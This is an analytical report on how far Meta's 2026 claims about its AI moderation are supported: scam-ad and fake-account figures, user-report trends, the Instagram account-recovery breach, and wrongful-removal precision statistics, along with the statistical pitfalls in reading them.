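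The last requirement is a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have affected the result. In the worked example, people and the AI together made only about 34 wrongful removals in a test of 10,000 posts, if the mistake rate means the wrong share of removals. A standard calculation that treats the two sets of removals as independent puts the fall in that share between roughly 24% and 79%, with 95% confidence. "More than 60%" could therefore describe a modest improvement or a very large one. Liu and colleagues give such ranges for their own models. In one experiment, a richer training method raised a small model's recall from 58% to 71%, but the ranges overlapped (47–68% and 59–83%), so even a gain of 13 percentage points was uncertain.

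## Do the scam figures show that fewer people are scammed?

Neither of Meta's two scam figures shows that fewer people are losing money or accounts, and Meta didn't say that they did. One counts attempts that an AI system stopped, and the other measures views of ads. To estimate the number of victims from either figure, a reader would need to know how much the AI missed and whether the scammers it stopped gave up or tried again.

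### 5,000 attempts a day

The first figure counts attempts to steal login details. Typically, a scammer sends someone a fake security warning with a link to a copy of Facebook's login page, then collects the password they type in. Meta said its AI was catching 5,000 of these attempts a day that no review team had caught, which would be about 1.8 million a year.

Stopping a scammer from taking over one account can protect several people. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints Reuters stories about scams on Meta's apps, describes a Canadian air force recruiter who lost control of her Facebook account in October 2024. An impostor used it to boast about cryptocurrency profits. A former colleague invested and lost C$40,000, and the impostor defrauded at least four more of her military colleagues before Meta took the account offline. The recruiter estimated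 that Meta had received more than 100 reports about the account.

The figure of 5,000 a day shows how many more attempts to steal logins the AI catches, but not what share of all attempts Meta now stops. If scammers make 10,000 attempts a day, the extra catches are half of them, but if they make 10 million, the share is 0.05%.

Meta also didn't define an attempt. If it counts messages, one scammer who sends the same link to 5,000 people could account for a whole day's total. If it counts fake login pages, blocking 5,000 of them might protect far more than 5,000 people. It's also unclear whether Meta stopped every attempt it counted. Its Transparency Center page uses the word "stopped", but its newsroom post uses "mitigating", which could include showing the user a warning. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), published eight days before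 the newsroom post, describes several tools that only warn people, such as an alert about a suspicious friend request.

Scammers also try again after they are blocked. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes scammers who imitated well-known convenience stores online to defraud buyers and sellers in Taiwan. As Meta blocked their web addresses, they registered slightly different ones, and Meta eventually blocked more than 10,000. The number of blocked attempts can therefore rise because detection has improved, but it can also rise because scammers are making more attempts, which doesn't help users.

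### A 7% fall in ad views

The second figure comes from the AI system that spotted a fake sporting goods shop. Meta said that after broader testing, this system cut views of ads "with scams and other serious violations" by 7%. Meta didn't say where it ran the test or what it compared the result with.

If Meta compared views before and after it switched the system on, other changes could have affected the result. For example, Meta staff believe that scams on its apps decline worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October, according to an internal document that Reuters obtained. If a before-and-after test ended that week, any such decline would look like an effect of the AI.

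Comparing two groups of users over the same period would avoid that problem but could overstate the AI's effect. Advertisers on Meta's apps compete in auctions, and when Meta blocks an ad for some people, its system may show the ad more often to others. Suppose two groups would each have seen 100 scam ads. The AI blocks four of them in the first group, and the advertisers spend the money on four more views in the second. The first group now sees 96 and the second 104, a gap of nearly 8%, but people still see 200 scam ads in total. Meta could avoid this by removing the ads for everyone or by testing whole advertisers instead of users. It may have done so, but it didn't describe the design.

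The 7% fall also includes views of ads with "other serious violations", but Meta didn't list those violations or say how many of the views were of scams. If 60 of every 100 of these views were of scams, a 7% fall could mean that scam views fell from 60 to 53, a 12% drop, while the others stayed at 40. It could also mean that scam views rose from 60 to 62 while the others fell from 40 to 31.

Even a real 7% fall in views of scam ads might not mean 7% fewer victims. A fake shoe shop may cost a customer $50, while a fake investment scheme can take someone's savings. The ads that are easiest to detect may also fool the fewest people. If the AI mostly removed those, views would fall by more than losses.

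### What 159 million removals can show

Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 436,000 a day. That figure covers ads for scams of every kind, while the 5,000 login scams are attempts to steal logins, many of which may arrive in messages. Because the two figures count different things, their ratio of about 1% doesn't measure how much the new AI adds.

The number of removed ads can't be converted into views either, because an ad that Meta rejects before it runs has no views, while one that it removes after a month may have had millions. Meta didn't say how many of the 159 million had already run. One outside estimate gives a rough idea of such ads' reach. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), the Lithuanian group Debunk.org reported pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities, and Meta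 took down 26,255 of them in 2025. Debunk.org estimated that these pages had about 5.9 million ads with a combined reach of 2.34 billion, an average of roughly 400 per ad, though a few ads may account for most of the total.

Meta also says it took down 92% of the 159 million ads before anyone reported them. This is another proactive rate, so it leaves out scams that nobody noticed and scams that users reported but Meta left up.

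Rejecting valid user reports can raise the proactive rate, the share of removed ads that Meta found before anyone reported them. For example, Meta's software might find 46 scam ads while users correctly report another 50. If Meta accepts only four of the reports, it removes 50 ads and its proactive rate is 92%. If it accepts all 50, it removes 96 ads and protects more people, but the rate falls to 48%.

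This is a practical concern because Meta has rejected many valid reports in the past. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and that Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of them. Those reports were about messages, not ads, and Meta said it hoped to reduce the share it dismissed to no more than 75%.

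Comparing how many scam ads companies remove doesn't help much either. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, while Meta had reported 134 million for most of 2025, and treats this as a sign that Meta was underperforming. But Google sells more ads and may define scams differently, and it may have removed more scam ads because it attracts more of them.

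### Detecting a scam and deciding to act

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that gave a much larger measure of the problem. In December 2024, Meta estimated that it was showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. This figure counts views, so it can include the same ad many times. Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from these ads. It also projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

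If the 7% fall had applied to all 15 billion of those daily views, people would have seen about a billion fewer scam ads a day, but still about 14 billion. A small percentage fall can be a large achievement even when most of the problem remains. This is only an illustration, since Meta didn't say that its test covered all its ads or used the same definition.

The documents also say that Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability that the advertiser was committing fraud. Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids". The higher price was supposed to make scams less profitable and reduce the number of people who saw them, but Meta kept the extra money from the ads that still ran.

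A high threshold protects honest businesses from being banned by mistake. If Meta's software gives 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent, and its estimates are accurate, then 800 are scammers and 200 are honest businesses. Banning them all would remove the 800 scammers but also cut off the 200 honest businesses from their customers. A better AI could score most of the scammers above 95% and most of the honest businesses far below it, which would let Meta ban more scammers without changing its threshold. But Meta could also ban more scammers with its existing software, by lowering the threshold and wrongly banning more honest businesses.

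Several other policies stood between detection and removal:

- **Repeat offences:** A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes and stayed.
- **Protected accounts:** When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, the ad kept running until a person had checked it. This could take days or never happen.
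- **Narrow rules:** Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules.
- **Lost revenue:** In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million.

The new AI could do the second check on a protected account's ad within seconds, which might prevent many of the views the ad gets while it waits for a reviewer. But an AI that applied Meta's rules perfectly would still have left up about 112 of the 146 scams from Singapore, because the rules didn't cover them. Better detection also wouldn't help much if Meta had already reached the limit on how much revenue it would give up.

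A Reuters reporter tested Meta's defences in November 2025 by placing ads that promised a 10% return every week. He bought access to protected accounts for $30 or less each and told the resellers that he intended to break Meta's rules. The ads went live within 20 minutes of submission, and more than 20,000 people saw them in a week. Meta's AI advertising tool offered him new versions, including one that promised "a steady weekly income". This was a single small test, months before the March announcement, but such an implausible promise should have been easy to detect.

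### Meta's reply and the fall in user reports

Meta disputes much of this account. Spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view", and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it had counted many legitimate ads. Stone also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said testing after Meta introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

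Meta hasn't replaced the 10% estimate with a better one, however. It told Platformer only that the true share was lower. At a briefing in March 2026, a reporter asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracked how much it earned from ads it later identified as scams. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, he called the 10% figure misleading but didn't give another.

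Meta's best evidence of progress is a fall in user reports of scam ads. Stone said in November 2025 that these had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), published a month later, gives a fall of more than 50% in 15 months. Meta didn't give the number of reports in either case.

A fall this large probably reflects some real improvement. Without one, more than half of the people who used to report scam ads would have had to stop noticing or reporting them. Some may have stopped, since users whose reports Meta rejects have little reason to file more, and scams can become more convincing. In its August threat report, Meta says that people often mistake the first stage of a scam for ordinary junk, and that donors to fake animal charities may never learn they were cheated. It warns that platforms can't rely only on user reports.

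The fall happened before Meta announced its new AI systems in March, so it isn't evidence that those systems work. Meta's earlier AI tools may have contributed to it.

### Checking who the advertisers are

Meta is also asking more advertisers to prove their identity, which makes it harder to tell what the AI has achieved. Anyone with a basic account can buy most ads, so a banned scammer can return with a new account. Verification makes that harder. In Taiwan, Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

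In 2024, 55% of Meta's advertising revenue came from verified advertisers. By March 2026 the share was 70%, and Meta aimed to reach 90% by the end of the year. When The Record asked why the goal wasn't 100%, Meta said that verification works best as one of several measures, and that the remaining revenue would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The documents also show that Meta estimated verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

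Taiwan's government required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Its digital ministry later said that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. The two results can't be compared directly because the ministry counted only certain types of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI and opened a website where citizens could report them.

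If scam ads decline across Meta's apps in 2026, the decline could have at least two causes, better AI and more verification. To separate their effects, Meta would need to compare places or groups of advertisers where it introduced one without the other.

### Where blocked scammers go

Meta's experience in Taiwan also showed that scams can move to other countries. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Meta stopped showing an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. According to a March 2025 document, the harm would move in the same way. A figure for Taiwan alone would have shown an improvement even though people in other countries saw more of the same ads.

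Scammers also move. On the day of the March announcement, Meta summarised its first threat report of 2026, saying it had removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East during 2025 and that these operations had grown more sophisticated. According to the August report, as police and technology companies put pressure on the compounds in Southeast Asia, similar activity appeared elsewhere. Sri Lanka arrested more than a thousand foreign nationals over cybercrime, and Meta found large networks in West Africa and South Asia. In October, Meta and 14 other technology companies joined police from ten countries in an operation against West African networks, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026).

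As Meta got better at detecting fake celebrities, scammers began posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check. Other kinds of impersonation may therefore have increased while reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell.

Meta itself concluded in August that the scam threat "did not recede this half so much as it shifted focus". Enforcement can still help, because scammers who have to find a new building, new accounts and a new story lose time and money, and some may give up. But scammers who move to text messages or another company's app disappear from Meta's figures without doing any less harm. The August report cites a Gallup survey, partly funded by Meta, which found that Americans encounter scams by phone and text message as often as on social media.

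### The European Commission's findings

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, reached a much harsher preliminary conclusion about Meta's work on scams. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of deceptive ads on Facebook and Instagram have generated billions of views in the EU. The Commission says Meta did not properly assess the risk of scam ads, including AI-generated videos or images in which public figures seem to endorse investments. It also says Meta did too little to reduce the risk, which had remained "largely unchanged" across the company's first four annual assessments.

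The Commission says Meta failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that scammers create to post large numbers of ads, often automatically. It also found Meta's tools for reporting scam ads inadequate. If users can't easily report an ad, they will file few reports however many scams they see, which is another reason to be careful with Meta's complaint figures.

The Commission's suggested remedies include advertiser verification, exchanging warnings with banks and "adequate training and resources" for human reviewers. The last is relevant to the claim that AI caught scams no review team had caught. If Meta's reviewers lacked the training or time to recognise scams, the AI may have beaten a weak standard, and better training might have helped reviewers catch some of the same scams. The Commission didn't publish any measurements of reviewers' performance, so this is only a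 possibility.

Meta told the Associated Press that it "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the last year. Meta had already published the 159 million figure in March, for 2025, so its defence included no newer count of removed ads.

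The findings are preliminary, and Meta can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before any decision. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. Based on 2025 results, the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and examined Meta's risk assessments and protective measures as a whole. It did not test the AI systems from the March announcement. Those systems could work well even if Meta's overall protection against scams is inadequate.

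Consumer groups have tried a more direct test by reporting ads and recording what happened. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, draws on work by 13 national groups. It says that Meta "rejected nearly 43% of ads that were flagged as illegal", which could mean either that Meta rejected the complaints about those ads or that it took the ads down. Either way, Meta left up at least four in ten of the ads that the groups considered illegal.

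### Which outcomes are public

Meta publishes more about its own actions than about what happens to its users. Governments have published some figures on victims and losses, but the ones available for this report predate Meta's new AI.

| Measure | Public figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads removed | 159 million in 2025 | How many people saw them first |
| User reports of scam ads | Down by more than half by late 2025 | The number of reports |
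| Prevalence of scam ads | None from Meta; 15 billion views a day in a leaked estimate | A regular estimate as a share of all ad views |
| Money lost | Meta's products played a part in 54% of UK payment scam losses in 2023 | Total losses through Meta's apps, before and after the new AI |
| Victims | Over 90% of social media fraud victims in Singapore, according to police in February 2024 | The number of victims worldwide, before and after the new AI |

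The most obvious omission is how common scams are. Platformer pointed out in November 2025 that no platform publicly reports this. Meta already estimates the prevalence of nudity and graphic violence by sampling what people see, and the leaked estimate suggests it can do something similar for scam ads. In March, Meta promised "more comprehensive" scam data in future reports, but the key findings of its next Community Standards Enforcement Report included new prevalence figures for nudity and violence and none for scams.

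Losses would be a better measure of harm, but they are harder to attribute. The British and Singaporean figures are shares, so they could fall because scams on other platforms increased. Totals, such as the more than $10 billion Americans lost to scams in 2023, include losses from scams that had nothing to do with Meta. All these figures leave out people who never realise they were cheated or are too embarrassed to report it.

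Banks can often see whether a person who clicked on an ad went on to send money, which Meta can't. Meta already exchanges information about scams with more than 50 financial institutions. If it introduced the new AI for some users before others, it could work with those banks to compare reported losses in the two groups. That would directly test whether the AI reduces the number of people who lose money, at least for scams that victims report.

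## Does the AI find fake accounts better than people do?

Meta has claimed that AI is better than people at finding fake accounts only for those that pose as celebrities, and it gave no figures for that comparison. Its 80% figure from March 2026 also concerns famous people, but it measures user complaints, not what the AI and the reviewers each found. Most fake accounts on Facebook don't pose as anyone famous. Years before the new systems existed, software was already finding nearly all the fake accounts Meta removed.

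### The December 2025 test

The comparison with people comes from a test Meta described in one sentence of its December 2025 integrity report. Meta wrote only that its latest LLMs had "outperformed" its automation and human review, which could mean they found more impostors, made fewer mistakes, or both. It's also unclear whether the LLMs beat the software and the reviewers separately or the two working together, which would be harder.

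The result is believable because the task suits an LLM. Its training text covers thousands of famous people, and may include where a Brazilian singer lives and which causes she supports. A contractor in another country may never have heard of her. The model would lose most of that advantage on a fake account that impersonates a private person.

### How the AI recognises an impostor

Software that only matches names will flag fans and people who share the name, and it may miss an impostor who adds a letter. Meta says its AI also checks profile details, posting patterns and other signs that an account is fake. Eight days before the March announcement, Meta gave more specific examples, including fake fan sentiment, misleading biographies and false associations with a public figure or brand.

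A fake account might use a singer's name with one extra letter, call itself her "private page", post only old concert photos, and invite fans to chat on another app. A keen fan might do any one of these things, but an account that does all of them is probably run by a scammer. An LLM can process the whole profile at once and compare it with information about the singer.

Comparing an account with what is known about the person works less well when little is known. When scammers switched from posing as celebrities to posing as doctors and soldiers, they chose identities that are harder for both victims and an AI to check. The AI might still notice suspicious behaviour, but Meta has published no results for these accounts.

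### What user reports measure

In March, Meta said its AI had "helped" to cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) repeated the figure in August but said that "our detection systems", which could include older tools, had contributed to the fall. The figure appears there in a passage about deepfakes (AI-generated videos of real people) that promote investment scams, so some of the user reports may have been about videos or ads, not accounts.

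Users report an impostor only if they notice it, so most reports probably come from people who weren't fooled. As with scam ads, removing the most obvious fakes could therefore reduce reports much more than it reduces losses.

The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to file one. The support assistant Meta launched with the March announcement can report impersonation accounts for users. It is unlikely to have caused the drop in reports that Meta announced the same day, but it could increase reports later even if the number of impostors stays the same.

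Faster removal can reduce reports too. Suppose a typical impostor account attracts one report a day and stays up for ten days. If the AI removes it after two, reports fall by 80%, even though scammers are creating just as many accounts. That wouldn't mean 80% of the impostors had gone, but it would still be an improvement, because each account would have less time to find victims.

A fall in reports also doesn't measure how often the AI removes legitimate accounts. Meta could eliminate almost all reports of fake celebrities by removing every account that mentions a celebrity, including fan pages and parodies.

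### Why the choice of celebrities matters

Some celebrities may rank among the most impersonated because of a temporary surge, in which case their numbers would fall even without AI. This is known as regression to the mean.

As an extreme example, suppose Meta tracks 1,000 celebrities, and every month scammers run a big campaign impersonating ten of them. Those ten get 1,000 reports each and the other 990 get 100 each. An analyst lists the ten most impersonated celebrities in January, who have 10,000 reports between them. In February the scammers choose ten others, so reports for the celebrities on the list fall by 90%, to 1,000. Yet the total for all 1,000 celebrities is 109,000 in both months.

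Real scammers are more consistent than this, since some celebrities are useful to them year after year, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole 80% fall. Meta could rule out this effect by choosing the celebrities from one period's reports and measuring the change from the next period onwards, but it didn't say how it chose them.

### Facial recognition was in use at the same time

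Meta was also using facial recognition to catch scam ads that feature celebrities. According to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024), which the company has updated several times, when its software suspects that an ad is a scam using a public figure's image, it compares the face in the ad with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta determines that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. In testing, expanding this technology more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads that Meta detected and removed.

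In September 2025, Meta extended facial recognition to accounts suspected of impersonating public figures in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Meta removes the impostor account if the profile pictures match, a spokesperson said in Engadget's *Meta is bringing new facial recognition tools*. By then, Meta was protecting nearly 500,000 public figures from scams that misuse their likeness. The most impersonated celebrities were probably among them, so the same people may have benefited from both facial recognition and the new AI.

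User reports of celebrity scam ads were also already falling. In the first half of 2025, they fell by 22% worldwide as a share of ad impressions (the number of times Meta showed ads). Comparing this with the 80% figure can't show how much the new AI added, because the 22% figure covers ads featuring any celebrity, while the 80% figure covers only the most impersonated ones. The 22% figure also adjusts for changes in how many ads people see, and Meta didn't mention a similar adjustment for the 80% figure.

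Meta could separate the two effects by listing the most impersonated celebrities, keeping facial recognition on for all of them and turning on the new AI for a randomly chosen half. Regression to the mean would affect both halves equally, so a large difference in reports would be good evidence that the AI was responsible.

### More than a billion fake accounts in three months

Impersonation of famous people is a small part of the fake-account problem. Meta counts both accounts created to break its rules and harmless ones, such as a personal profile for a pet or a business, as fake. In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, Meta says it acted on 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth.

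In the first half of 2025, Meta removed about 10 million profiles that posed as well-known content creators, according to TipRanks' *Meta Removes 10 Million Fake Profiles as It Cracks Down on Spam*. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) gives the trade body VAB's total for the year, compiled from Meta's data. Subtracting the last two quarters leaves about 1.7 billion fake accounts for the first half. Even if all 10 million profiles counted as fake accounts, they would be about 0.6% of that total.

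That percentage understates the harm impersonators do, because most of the other accounts never reach anyone. Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, explains why. Schultz, then Meta's vice-president of analytics, describes three stages of enforcement:

- **Before sign-up:** Meta blocks attempts to create accounts, sometimes by shutting out whole ranges of internet addresses. It can't count the accounts this prevents, so it leaves them out of its figures.
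- **At sign-up:** Software looks for signs such as suspicious email addresses and removes many accounts within minutes. Meta counts these removals, although the accounts did no harm.
- **After sign-up:** Meta removes accounts that seemed genuine at first but later behaved suspiciously. It counts these too.

The number of fake accounts Meta removes is a poor measure of how well any system works. Immediately deleting 100 million accounts created by an unsophisticated spammer adds 100 million to the total without protecting any users, while blocking the same spammer before sign-up adds nothing. The total has varied widely, from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, as Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament in May.

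Human reviewers play little part in finding these accounts. Meta told the committee that its automated systems had found 99.9% of the 1.1 billion before any user reported them. That was about 12 million accounts a day, far more than people could examine. In 2019, Schultz had already put the share above 99%, so the high rate long predates the new AI.

Users reported the remaining 0.1% first, which is still roughly a million accounts in three months. The percentage excludes fake accounts that neither software nor users noticed. Better AI could help with both groups, and convincing impostors may be much more common in them than among the accounts Meta deletes within minutes.

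### How Meta estimates the fake accounts that remain

Schultz recommends focusing on prevalence, which for fake accounts means their share of active users rather than of content views. Meta estimated this share at about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Meta told investors that Facebook had more than 2 billion daily users, so 5% would be at least 100 million.

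Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for US regulators, includes a related estimate that less than 5% of daily users across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp combined had only "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam accounts, in the last quarter of 2025. Meta bases the estimate on a limited sample of accounts, which reviewers check for information and behaviour that seem inauthentic.

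This method relies on human reviewers to recognise fake accounts, so any fake that fools them counts as genuine. The estimate therefore can't show whether AI finds fake accounts that people miss.

Meta also leaves out anyone who has at least one ordinary active account. If Meta recognised that the same scammer ran a normal personal profile and 50 fake celebrity accounts, it wouldn't count that scammer. This makes sense for investors, who want to know how many real people use the apps, but makes the figure less useful for measuring impersonation.

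The rise from 4% to 5% on Facebook may not mean that fake accounts became more common. In the same quarter, Meta changed its method for the combined estimate by adding new data and focusing on recent activity, and it believes this raised that estimate. The change may also explain the rise on Facebook, but Meta doesn't discuss Facebook separately in the filing. Rounding could also exaggerate the rise, since an increase from 4.4% to 4.6% would appear as 4% and 5%.

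Chance also affects the estimate, and Meta doesn't give its sample size in the filing. If it examined 1,000 accounts and judged 50 of them fake, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 3.6% to 6.4%. At the same rate, a sample of 10,000 would narrow the interval to about 4.6% to 5.4%.

Earlier figures have changed for technical reasons. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) attributes a rise in removals in the second quarter of 2023 to a new counting method, adopted after EU law gave users longer to appeal. A bug also made Meta slightly overestimate the prevalence of fake accounts in early 2024.

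Meta's summary of its enforcement report for the first half of 2026 suggests little has changed since then. Meta wrote that prevalence had stayed consistent in most areas, with exceptions only for nudity and violence. If fake accounts had become much rarer after Meta introduced its new AI, the company would probably have mentioned it.

### Fakes that look ordinary one at a time

In its August threat report, Meta describes a network of more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that it believes were being held for later use in scams. Most were dormant, so classifiers had little behaviour to assess. One sign that the accounts were fake was their names, which a program had apparently generated in Hindi without following the rules of the language. Some were unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants.

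A second network had more than 500,000 accounts and pages. It used AI-generated religious, political and celebrity posts to find people for a gift-card scam. Many of the posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns. A few devices controlled a very large number of the accounts. A human reviewer or an LLM that saw only one account at a time would have had little chance of noticing this.

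Detecting these networks requires comparing accounts with each other, while detecting an account that impersonates a singer requires a comparison with the real person. An AI that is good at detecting impersonators may be no better than Meta's older software at detecting networks. The fake accounts that scammers create to post ads, which the European Commission criticised in December, may also be easier to find through shared devices or payment details than through their profiles.

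### One hijacked account

Meta's account-takeover example involves a real person's account under someone else's control, not a fake account. Meta's AI detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Combining such signs can be very effective for detecting takeovers.

Suppose that on a given day, hijackers control 100 of a million accounts. Among the other accounts, 2% have a login from a new location, 1% have a new password and 2% have an edited profile. Half of the hijacked accounts show all three signs. An alarm based only on location would flag about 20,000 innocent users. If the three signs are unrelated among innocent users, an alarm that requires all three would flag about four innocent users and 50 hijacked accounts, a precision of 93%.

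But the signs are often related. Someone who moves abroad may log in from a new city, change an old password and update their profile on the same day. If one innocent user in 10,000 does this, the same alarm flags about 100 of them along with the 50 hijacked accounts, and its precision falls to 33%. It misses the other 50 hijackings in both cases.

Meta's one success story can show that its system is able to catch a takeover, but not how many takeovers it misses or how many people it wrongly locks out. It also doesn't show what an LLM adds, since a simple rule could have flagged an account with all three signs.

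### The Instagram breach

Two months after the March announcement, attackers took over Instagram accounts through one of Meta's AI-assisted tools. CyberInsider's *Meta notifies 20,000 Instagram users whose accounts were hijacked* (2026) reports that Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The tool, which helps people regain access to their accounts, had let attackers obtain password reset links for accounts they didn't own. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* reports that Meta confirmed the flaw had affected 20,225 accounts.

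Some reports described this as hackers tricking an AI support bot. Meta said the recovery tool had worked as intended and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* reports that the company also promised to fix the check that should have compared email addresses with existing account information.

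The flaw was in account recovery, so the breach isn't evidence that Meta's AI is bad at judging content or spotting fake celebrities. It is more relevant to the takeover claim. An attacker who used one of these links would have changed the password and probably logged in from a new location, two of the three signs in Meta's example. A good detection system might have stopped some of the takeovers if it was running on Instagram at the time. It is unclear from published reports of the breach whether it was.

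## Did wrongful removals fall across Facebook and Instagram?

Meta reports that wrongful removals fell sharply in the United States in the first half of 2025, well before it announced the AI systems that it says outperform its reviewers. Its regular worldwide figures, which begin in the third quarter of 2025, show a clear improvement on Instagram and hardly any on Facebook. These figures combine decisions by AI and by people, so they can't confirm the solicitation result, but they do show whether enforcement as a whole became more accurate while Meta was introducing the new systems.

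### How Meta estimates its mistakes

Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* page covers how much content Meta removed, how precise the removals were and how many were false positives. The precision figure comes from samples of removed content that people re-check.

Meta estimates the number of wrongful removals by multiplying the number of removals by the share that were wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company does this separately for each rule and adds up the results, because the overall share that were wrong mostly reflects the rules with the most removals. For example, Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement.

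Suppose Meta removed 100 million items as spam with 99% precision and 5 million as violent threats with 70% precision. It would have wrongly removed 1 million items as spam and 1.5 million as threats. Overall precision would be nearly 98%, and applying that figure to the threats would give about 120,000 mistakes instead of 1.5 million. When Meta has too few samples for a rule, it uses the precision of a broader group, so its estimates for rare violations may partly reflect other rules.

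Neither measure includes the violations that Meta missed. Meta says its precision figure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions and doesn't say which ones it excludes. Both measures count pieces of content, so they don't show how many accounts Meta wrongly disabled. They also give every item equal weight, so a deleted news report from a war zone counts the same as a deleted "nice pic" comment.

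### The figures since December 2024

| Period | What Meta reported | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | One to two in ten removals may have been mistakes | Excludes action against large-scale spam attacks |
| Q4 2024 to end of Q1 2025 | Mistakes cut in half | United States |
| By Q2 2025 | Mistakes down more than 75% on a weekly basis | United States |
| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Worldwide, most enforcement actions |
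| Q4 2025 | Rate of mistakes consistent, but wrongful removals more than doubled "during a very brief period" because of a bug | Worldwide |
| End of H1 2026 | Precision around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The first row is hard to compare with the later ones. One to two mistakes in ten means precision of 80% to 90%, and Instagram's 87% in the third quarter of 2025 falls within that range. The December figure also excluded large-scale spam attacks. Meta doesn't say that its later figures exclude them, and it uses spam as the example when it warns that overall precision mostly reflects the rules with the most removals.

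Including spam removals in the calculation could raise precision even if enforcement didn't improve. For example, if 85 of 100 other removals and 95 of 100 spam removals are correct, precision is 85% without spam and 90% with it.

The counts have a similar problem. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, on the conservative news site The Post Millennial, that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Those numbers are consistent with Meta's percentages. At 90% precision on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, they would imply about 490 million total removals, less than 1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items that Meta says people produced that quarter.

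Together they come to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day. Meta said only that it had been removing "millions" of items a day in December 2024. If that meant 3 million, an error rate of 10% to 20% would mean 300,000 to 600,000 wrongful removals a day. So the worldwide number may have fallen during 2025, but the published figures don't show whether it did. The American figures are better evidence of a fall, although Meta gave only percentages, not the underlying numbers.

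A quarterly average can also hide a short burst of mistakes. If the bug in late 2025 had doubled a normal rate of 570,000 wrongful removals a day for three days, it would have added about 1.7 million but raised the quarter's total by only 3%. Bugs like this are a particular risk of automation because software can repeat one error across millions of posts before anyone notices.

### Comparing the site-wide figures with the March test

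Between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026, the share of removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% to about 8% on Instagram, a drop of more than a third. On Facebook, it fell from just under 10% to about 9%. If the 60% cut in mistakes from the solicitation test had applied to every rule, the share would have fallen to about 4% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram.

There was little reason to expect a fall in wrongful removals so soon. Meta was only beginning to deploy the new systems in March, and solicitation accounts for few removals. In Meta's EU data for early 2025, solicitation and sexually explicit language together made up less than 3% of removals on Facebook. If a fifth of those were mistakes, cutting the mistakes by 60% would prevent about three wrongful removals for every 1,000 removals of all kinds. That would raise precision by 0.3 percentage points, too little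 to notice in a figure that Meta rounds to the nearest point.

Meta said its rate of mistakes had stayed consistent in late 2025, so most of Instagram's improvement probably came in the first half of 2026, when the rollout was starting. AI may have contributed, but in its main findings for that period, Meta doesn't credit AI with the higher precision.

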